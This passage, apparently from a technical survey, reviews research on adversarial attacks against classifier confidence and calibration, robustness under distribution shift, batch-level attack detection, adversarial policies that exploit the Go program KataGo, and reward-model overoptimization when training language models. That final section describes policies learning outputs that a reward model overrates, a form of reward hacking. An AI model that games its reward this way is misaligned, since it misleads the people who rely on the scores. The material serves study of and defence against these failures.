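| Up to 0.03 per pixel value | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Up to 0.06 per pixel value | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| $\ell_2$ length up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Up to 10 pixels, any change | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
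| Altered noise | 86.3% | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |

Much of the protection carried over to new types of attack, and the new method lost less accuracy on ordinary images. The network also rejected altered noise, which is striking because it had not trained on noise. On CIFAR-10, however, the method did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training, and neither method withstood changes twice as large.

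The results also depend heavily on how hard the attacker searches. On house numbers, networks trained with the new method had an error rate of 23.6% under the best single attack and 39.1% under all the attacks combined. With adversarial training, the rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. A better search might therefore find more errors in networks trained with the new method.

This defence does not stop underconfidence attacks, and probably makes them easier, because it trains the network to lose confidence after a small change. The error rates above do not reflect this weakness, since they exclude images that the threshold rejects. Despite its name, the method also does little to improve calibration on ordinary images. A later comparison measured its ECE at 2.37% on CIFAR-10, against 2.49% for standard training, and at 7.95% on CIFAR-100, against 6.11%.

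### Label smoothing by ease of attack

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, which tested whether the images easiest to attack are also the worst calibrated. They found the smallest change that would alter the network's answer on each test image, and sorted the images into ten equal groups by the size of that change. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ECE was highest for the images that needed the smallest changes and close to zero for those that needed the largest. Confidence was well above accuracy for the images that needed the smallest changes. ImageNet followed the same general trend, except that the most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated.

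Qin and colleagues used this pattern to improve label smoothing, a standard technique that trains a network towards slightly uncertain labels. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the right class is 0.91 instead of 1. Their method gives each of the ten groups its own target. After every pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy on validation images that are equally easy to attack, and adjusts the group's target $t$ by

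$$t \leftarrow t - \alpha\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. If a group has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers its target by 0.02. Easily attacked images usually end up with softer labels.

On CIFAR-10, this cut the ECE from 2.49% to 0.64%, compared with 1.07% for ordinary label smoothing and 0.80% for temperature scaling. It also helped under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the average ECE was 16.7% with standard training, 10.1% with ordinary smoothing and 6.4% with the new method. On corrupted ImageNet images, the new method lowered it from 10.7% to 6.9%, though an ensemble of five standard networks did better, at 4.2%.

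Qin and colleagues trained and tested on unattacked images. Their results show that how easily an image can be attacked helps identify where a network is overconfident, but not that the method resists calibration attacks.

### Less overconfident, but not always better calibrated

Adversarial training reduces overconfidence. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. The robust networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, even on unaltered images. On images altered with projected gradient descent (PGD), the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the robust networks' confidence still helped identify errors.

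The robust networks' advantage was smaller in other tests. On unaltered images, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in robust and ordinary networks. The ordinary networks also did almost as well as the robust ones at telling correctly classified originals from images altered by a query-based attack. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks have adapted to the gradient-based attacks used in their training. They also conclude that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on unaltered data.

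A network can be less overconfident and still badly calibrated if it becomes underconfident. Emde and colleagues attacked both kinds of network without changing any answers. Their calibration errors, measured using bins with equal numbers of images, include these results for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Network | No attack | Lower the true class | Lower the chosen class | Raise the chosen class |
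|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3.1% | 18.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20.7% | 23.5% | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 3.7% | 47.2% | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 9.0% | 11.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

Adversarial training made calibration much more stable, but on CIFAR-10 the robust network was worse calibrated before any attack than the standard network was under the most damaging attack. This was because both robust networks were underconfident, and raising their confidence improved their calibration, as the last column shows.

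Stable calibration does not guarantee a stable ranking either. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an EfficientNet-B0 trained partly on adversarial examples. With a budget of 0.0005, its AURC rose from 0.073 to 0.145, about half the level the standard version reached. With a budget of 0.005, it rose to 0.570, almost the worst possible. The network's training method was meant to improve ordinary accuracy, so stronger adversarial training might protect the ranking better.

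### Certified bounds on calibration

Emde and colleagues also tried to bound the damage from any attack within a budget. They started with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. For each image, existing theorems give a radius within which the answer cannot change, and lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ on the confidence there.

These limits give an exact bound on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The worst case puts every right answer at its lower limit and every wrong answer at its upper limit:

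$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{right}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right).$$

Suppose a model gives eight right answers, each with a confidence of 0.90, and two wrong answers, each with a confidence of 0.60. If no attack can lower the confidence in a right answer below 0.70 or raise the confidence in a wrong one above 0.80, the Brier score is 0.08 without an attack and at most 0.20 with one.

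The ECE is harder to bound because errors within a bin can cancel. If one right and one wrong answer share a bin, both with confidence 0.50, each is off by 0.50, but the bin's average confidence matches its accuracy. Finding the worst case requires choosing both the confidences and the bins they fall into. Emde and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately. Their solver can miss the worst case, so the result is an estimate, not a strict certificate.

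They then trained networks on the changes this search found. The table gives the estimated worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10, counting only images whose answers are certified at the given $\ell_2$ radius. At each radius, the figure is for the best-calibrated network among those whose certified accuracy was close to the highest.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Further adversarial training | Training on calibration attacks |
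|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83 to 86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74 to 78% | 27.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56 to 59% | 49.3% | 42.7% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35 to 38% | 56.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% |

Most of the improvement at a radius of 0.50 came from training for longer. Training on calibration attacks made a clear difference only at 1.00, and on ImageNet the gains were just one or two percentage points. Even the best networks had an estimated worst-case error above 40% at a radius of 0.50. That radius is less than a third of the $\ell_2$ length allowed by the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value.

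Among all the networks that Emde and colleagues trained, those with higher certified accuracy tended to have better certified calibration at small radii and worse at large ones. They suggest, but did not test, that certifying an answer over a large radius requires a wide gap between the top class and the runner-up, and that training for this gap can make a network overconfident.

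## Attack and distribution shift measured together, from 2022

Calibration gets worse under distribution shift even without an attack. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested many methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and showed that calibration error generally grew with the strength of the shift.

Distribution shift can also help an attacker. A threshold chosen on old data can let through more errors, and shifted inputs can lie closer to a decision boundary, so that a smaller change flips the answer. Harmless new inputs can set off so many alarms that an attack goes unnoticed.

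### Unseen subtypes

When an image becomes noisy or blurred, a network's confidence usually falls along with its accuracy, though not far enough. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a shift that leaves image quality unchanged. They trained networks to sort images into broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, then tested them on kinds of dog and fungus missing from the training data. The correct answer was still one of the categories the networks had been trained on. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50.

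| Data | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen subtypes | Confidence, seen subtypes | Confidence, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| Living things, 17 categories | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Objects, 26 categories | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| Species, 25 biological orders | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

On the ImageNet data, the confidence scores implied about 18 errors per 100 images of unseen subtypes, but there were 39. Su and colleagues also compared unseen subtypes with corruptions that reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy by the same amount. Confidence fell by an average of 9.9 points for the subtypes and 17.3 for the corruptions, so the model was less overconfident on the corrupted images.

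Corrections fitted to the seen subtypes transferred poorly. On the ImageNet data, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.5% to 1.4% on seen subtypes, but only from 21.7% to 17.8% on unseen ones. A temperature fitted to the unseen subtypes would have closed most of the gap, but an operator would have to know which inputs came from unseen subtypes to use it. The ranking of answers by confidence also got worse.

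Detectors helped little. At a threshold that flagged 5% of images from seen subtypes, a detector based on low confidence flagged only 12 to 16% of images from unseen subtypes on the first three datasets, and 6% on the species data. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored unseen subtypes as slightly more familiar than seen ones, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47. Su and colleagues explain that a network trained only on broad categories learns to represent all dogs alike, so the detector scores a new kind of dog as familiar. An attacker who knew which subtypes were missing from the training data could therefore submit unaltered photographs of them and get many confident errors past the threshold.

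More varied training data reduced overconfidence on unseen subtypes. The ImageNet training set had 117 kinds of dog, and the network stayed calibrated on new kinds. Categories with few subtypes became the most overconfident. In a controlled test with a fixed number of images per category, raising the number of subtypes from one to four shrank the gap in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes from 31 points to 23.

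Changing the training method can help too. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that networks were best calibrated early in training and then grew overconfident while gaining little accuracy. Their method keeps a copy of the early network and penalises the final network if its predictions move too far from the copy's. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model, on multiple-choice science questions and measured its ECE on a hard set called ARC-Challenge.

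| Fine-tuning data | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 17.2% | 3.6% |
| ARC-Easy, an easier set | 18.3% | 9.3% |

The new method was much better calibrated in both cases, but its calibration error was more than twice as large when the training questions came from the easier set. An operator who measured calibration only on familiar questions would have set thresholds based on the smaller error.

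### Robust accuracy on shifted images

Neither of these studies included an attacker. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 robust image classifiers, 187 of them from published work, on images that differed from the training data. The 23 dataset shifts were 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, and 8 alternative datasets for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, including one of household objects photographed from unusual angles. Every image belonged to one of the model's classes, so the benchmark does not cover altered images of unfamiliar things.

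Separate tests kept the original images but used six attacks that the models had not been trained against. Two allowed larger changes or measured the change with a different norm. Of the other four, one recoloured the image, one distorted its shape, and two limited the change by a learned measure of visual similarity.

The first two columns of figures below give the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points. The last two give the highest robust accuracy that Li and colleagues predict for existing methods.

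| Training data and budget | Fall on shifted images | Fall under new attacks | Ceiling on shifted images | Ceiling under new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

The averages hide large differences between shifts. For the CIFAR-10 models in the first row, robust accuracy fell by 30 points in fog and 32 when the contrast changed. Some models were also unusually vulnerable to particular shifts. One published method lost 46 points when the images had Gaussian noise, although the average loss was 9.

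The model with the highest robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images shows how distribution shift helps an attacker. On shifted images, its accuracy without an attack fell from 93.2% to 76.0%, and its robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%.

| Outcome | Original images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without an attack | 6.8% | 24.0% |
| Right, but an attacker can flip the answer | 22.5% | 31.6% |
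| Right under attack | 70.7% | 44.4% |

Among images the model classified correctly, the share an attacker could flip rose from 24% (22.5/93.2) to 42% (31.6/76.0). Most of the 26-point fall in robust accuracy came from images the model now got wrong even without an attack, but 9 points came from correct answers that had become easier to attack. A weaker model, trained with a standard method called TRADES, showed a similar rise, from 38% to 52%. These shares are lower bounds, since a stronger attack might flip more images.

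### Smaller margins

Li and colleagues did not measure how far images were from the decision boundary, but a rough calculation suggests that smaller distances could explain the result. Give each image a signed distance to the boundary, positive if the model is right. The answer survives an attack if this distance is larger than the budget. Suppose the distances follow a normal distribution, and the shift moves every image towards the boundary by the same amount. If accuracy falls from $a$ to $a'$ and robust accuracy was $r$ before the shift, robust accuracy after it should be

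$$r' = \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(a') - \Phi^{-1}(a) + \Phi^{-1}(r)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For the leading model, this gives $\Phi(0.71 - 1.49 + 0.54) = \Phi(-0.24)$, or about 41%, a little below the measured 44.4%. For the TRADES model it gives 29%, against a measured 32%.

The shift that made these models less accurate is therefore enough to explain why an attacker could flip more of their correct answers. After the shift, an image may still be on the correct side of the decision boundary but closer to it than before.

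### Predicting robustness under shift

Models that were more robust on ordinary images were usually more robust on shifted ones. For most dataset shifts, a straight line relating the two explained over 90% of the variation between models. Other researchers had already found a similar pattern for ordinary accuracy. According to the project's website, OODRobustBench, a pattern in accuracy does not imply one in robustness, because the two usually trade off against each other.

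Li and colleagues obtained their ceilings by extending these lines to a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images. Their leading CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 70.7% on ordinary images and 44.4% on shifted ones, and the weakest model in their main comparison had 43.3% and 25.3%. A line through just these two models has a slope of 0.70 and reaches 65% on shifted images when robust accuracy on ordinary images is 100%, close to the 66% they predicted from all their models. The slope can be much lower for a single shift, such as about 0.1 for ImageNet pictures in fog, where ten points of extra robust accuracy on clear pictures added about one point in fog.

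The ceilings are less certain than the measured drops, because no model came close to 100%. The lines also fitted some shifts poorly, and the models that departed from the lines on those shifts were mostly among the best. The 43% ceiling on ImageNet suggests that current methods are limited, but a new method could follow a different line.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the most robust models lose the most under shift. This is true in percentage points, but less clear as a share of each model's robust accuracy. On shifted images, the leading model lost 26 points (37%) and the weakest lost 18 points (42%).

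Training for ordinary shift does not replace training against attacks. CARD-Deck, a method that led a public ranking for corrupted images, classified 83.5% of shifted images correctly without an attack, more than the leading robust model did, but only 0.5% under attack.

### Robustness in unseen domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks on several kinds of images, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested them on a kind left out of training, such as photographs. They found that adversarial robustness carried over, and that networks that were more robust on the training kinds were also more robust on the new one.

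The table gives results for adversarially trained networks with a budget of 2/255. In each cell, the first figure is for the training domains and the second for the unseen one. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Images | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers an attacker can flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 92.8%, 75.3% | 76.0%, 56.7% | 18%, 25% |
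| OfficeHome: everyday objects | 72.0%, 52.2% | 52.3%, 34.0% | 27%, 35% |
| VLCS: photographs from four collections | 79.7%, 69.2% | 58.8%, 47.1% | 26%, 32% |
| Camelyon17: tissue samples from hospitals | 95.3%, 91.4% | 83.3%, 61.0% | 13%, 33% |
| TerraIncognita: wildlife cameras | 71.6%, 27.5% | 52.9%, 4.0% | 26%, 86% |

Adversarial training clearly remained useful in most new domains. In the unseen hospital, it raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 61%. But in all five cases, an attacker could flip a larger share of the adversarially trained networks' correct answers in the unseen domain than in the training domains, so these results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. Networks with ordinary training showed no comparable increase, but only because an attacker could already flip nearly all their correct answers on the training domains (98% on PACS).

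The hospital result is the most worrying for anyone who monitors a system by its accuracy. Accuracy fell by only 4 points in the new hospital, while the share of correct answers an attacker could flip rose from 13% to 33%. The rough calculation above predicts a robust accuracy of 74% there, but the measured figure was 61%. It predicts 14% for the wildlife cameras, where the measured figure was 4%, and 47% for PACS, where it was 57%. Ordinary accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how much robustness a particular shift will remove.

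Alhamoud and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to certify a radius around each image, which comes closer to measuring margins. On PACS, the average radius for changes to pixel values was only about 6% smaller in unseen domains. Certified accuracy fell four times as much on the medical data as on PACS.

They also could not predict the loss from how different the new images looked. Photographs were the PACS domain least like the other three by a standard measure of visual similarity. Yet when photographs were the unseen domain, the certified radius for moving the image sideways or up and down was slightly larger on them than on the training domains.

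### Adversarial training and spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that often appears with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, such as water behind a duck. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed that adversarial training can make a network rely more on such cues.

Their theory uses a model that predicts a number $y$ from a weighted sum of features, $\theta \cdot x$. If an attacker can change the features by $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the worst squared error on an example is

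$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon} \bigl(y - \theta \cdot (x+\delta)\bigr)^2 = \bigl(|y - \theta \cdot x| + \varepsilon \|\theta\|_q\bigr)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The attack adds $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$ to the size of the error, so adversarial training favours weights with a small $\ell_q$ norm. Suppose a core feature determines the answer, and a spurious feature always equals the core feature in training. A model can fit the training data equally well with a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, $q$ is also 2, and the norm is 1 for the first choice and $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.71$ for the second. Adversarial training therefore leads the model to use both features, because the attacker then has to divide the budget between them. If the spurious feature equals the negative of the core feature after deployment, the two terms cancel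 and the prediction is always zero.

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $q$ is 1 and both choices have a norm of 1, so using the spurious feature has no advantage. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on that feature alone gives the same predictions with a norm of only 0.33, and adversarial training would push the model to drop the core feature altogether.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. In one test, they replaced each object's background with one from the same class or from a random class, and measured how much accuracy fell with the random-class backgrounds. Accuracy fell more than in an ordinary network for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For one ResNet-50 trained against strong $\ell_2$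 attacks, it fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

The harm depended on the kind of shift. On images corrupted by noise or blur, which affect the object and its background alike, the robust networks kept about the same proportion of their ordinary accuracy as standard networks did. They kept a smaller proportion than standard networks on photographs taken in people's homes, where the usual backgrounds and viewpoints are missing.

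A spurious cue can improve robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that usually matched the class. The more closely the tint matched the class, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. Robust accuracy measured on familiar images may therefore depend partly on such cues, in which case a shift that removed them would lower it.

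In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang found conditions under which the effect reverses. They trained a linear classifier, used it to alter the training data, trained a second classifier on the altered data, and tested the second on data where the spurious cue was no longer informative. Small $\ell_\infty$ changes improved accuracy when the cue matched the label only moderately often in training. These changes also helped when the match was nearly perfect, provided the core feature separated the classes more easily than the cue did. When the spurious correlation was strong and the cue separated the classes more easily, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes could reduce accuracy.

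This may explain why the $\ell_\infty$ networks in the background test gave mixed results, but Wang and colleagues tested only linear classifiers on synthetic data. They say it is hard to measure how easily a feature separates the classes in real data, so engineers cannot yet use their result to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm a particular system.

### Telling harmless change from attack

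A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs becomes less useful when many harmless inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose it receives 10,000 inputs a day, ten of them attacks, and flags nine of the attacks and 5% of the rest. Reviewers see about 509 alarms a day, of which 1.8% are attacks. If a harmless distribution shift raises the false alarm rate to 30%, they see about 3,000 alarms, of which 0.3% are attacks. If they raise the detector's threshold to get back to 500 alarms, they will probably miss some of the attacks they used to catch.

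Testing inputs in batches can help, because a pattern that is too weak to detect in one image may be clear across 50. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones, using two measurements of the classifier's internal values $f(x)$. The first is how widely the values are spread. With a Gaussian similarity function $k$, which equals 1 for identical inputs, the spread of a set of inputs is

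$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[k(f(x), f(x'))\bigr],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two different inputs from the set. The test statistic is the squared difference between the spread of the batch and that of the reference set. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5, and the statistic is 0.01. The second measurement adds random noise to each input many times and records how the internal values vary in response, since adversarial examples often react less stably.

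To decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, the method pools the batch with the reference set, then repeatedly divides the pool at random and recomputes the statistic. If 3 of 99 random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04$, and the system raises an alarm at the 5% level. If the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution, the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

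The method worked well on batches made up entirely of adversarial examples. With CIFAR-10 images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD) within a budget of 4/255, it detected every batch of ten. When the attacker also tried to keep the statistic low, it still detected 82% of batches of ten and all batches of 30. It did worse against an adaptive attack that searched for the smallest possible changes, detecting 44.8% of batches of 50. A recent detector that examines one image at a time detected none of the images from an equivalent attack.

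The 5% guarantee does not apply after a harmless shift, because the test checks for any difference in distribution. Zhou and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Used separately, the two measurements flagged 9.8% and 7.8% of these harmless batches. The attacked batches differed from the reference set much more than the harmless ones did, so with thresholds that flagged only 1% of harmless batches, each measurement still caught more than 99% of attacked batches.

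An alarm can therefore distinguish a large attack from a mild, harmless shift if the operator has examples of that shift to set the threshold with. But CIFAR-10.1 is a very mild shift, and the attack was not designed to evade detection. Data from a new hospital or an unseen species could change the model's internal values much more. Updating the reference set with recent inputs would reduce false alarms, but if some of those inputs came from an attacker, the system would start treating them as normal.

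Mixing adversarial images with ordinary ones also weakens the test. The next table gives the share of mixed batches that the test flagged at an attack budget of 8/255.

| Adversarial share of the batch | Batch of 100 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

At 1%, the detection rate is close to the false alarm rate on clean batches and no higher than the rate at which the spread measurement flagged harmless CIFAR-10.1 photographs.

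Zhou and colleagues do not present the method as a way to judge single inputs. They can rank the images in a flagged batch by how much each contributed to the alarm, but the ranking has no guarantee. For individual images, Tramèr's proof that reliable detection is nearly as hard as robust classification still applies. A system that must act on each input as it arrives may also act on the altered one before the batch is complete.

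## Language models, reward models and game players, from 2022

Models that don't process images can also fail confidently. In a board game, an attacker searches for moves that lead a program into positions it misjudges. Training a language model can become a search for outputs that a reward model scores too highly, even though nobody intends an attack. A chatbot user can search for wordings that make the chatbot fail.

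### A Go program certain of winning

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, and it learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each next move and an estimate of its chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to search through possible continuations. The steps in this search are called visits, and their number measures how much computation goes into a move.

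In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary played ordinary legal moves. It started from random weights, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but could not use its weights.

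The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the patched program and produced a second adversary that exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This cyclic attack also worked against KataGo without the passing rule.

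| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary that beats KataGo plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, so it wins only by exploiting a particular error in KataGo's play.

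KataGo's estimated chance of winning gave almost no warning of these losses. It typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo remained confident even many moves after it could no longer save the position. Search did not reliably correct the error, probably because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. A rule to request human help when the estimate fell below 90% would usually have triggered too late.

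One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. KataGo is far harder to beat in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, studied KataGo for months and beat it 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start. Shin said he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with that advantage.

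### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games against a network using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different cyclic attack.

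In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones, training new adversaries against each. The first new defence used nine rounds of training in which an adversary and a defender took turns improving. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

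| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
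| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won 81% of games at 512 visits, but a version trained for longer won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But training the adversary in that row took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. People find the variants of the cyclic attack equally easy to counter, while a network that had learned to stop one variant often lost to the next.

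Go should favour the defender, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the program is much stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping a fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. They suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, because an opponent that plays the same way rarely creates the positions that would expose an error.

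Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games started from positions that already contained a ring, the original cyclic adversary succeeded 70.4% of the time against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and in the other studies, training a new adversary restored the attack.

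According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, training to correct particular blind spots continued through 2025. KataGo's developers began moving its main training run to transformers in August 2026. The result in the last row of the table gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the cyclic weakness.

### Training as a search for overrated answers

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Developers then adjust the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce higher-scoring answers.

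The score $\hat{r}(y)$ of an answer $y$ is its true quality $r(y)$ plus an error $e(y)$:

$$\hat{r}(y) = r(y) + e(y).$$

Training that raises the reward model's score favours both good answers and answers that the reward model greatly overrates, because both score highly. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but the reward model scores it above every ordinary answer. If the system generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it picks a bad answer about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this rises to 63%, and with 10,000 to over 99.9%. A flaw too rare to show up in an ordinary test can therefore determine which answer the system picks when it chooses from many.

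In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, because human judgements are expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised policies against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

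They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{init}}$ are the probabilities of an answer under the new and original policies. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

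The first formula is for generating $n$ answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and the second is for reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For the first method, $D_{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score changes as follows.

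| Answers generated | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than it was at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also held for 60,000.

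If an answer's quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the score, and rises half as fast when the two variances are equal. So a falling gold score means either that the errors have a different distribution or that the search reaches answers on which the reward model fails in some other way, as in the example of the one bad answer in 1,000.

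Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped only if the extra data was new, not repeated. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

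Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Such training often makes answers longer, but correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

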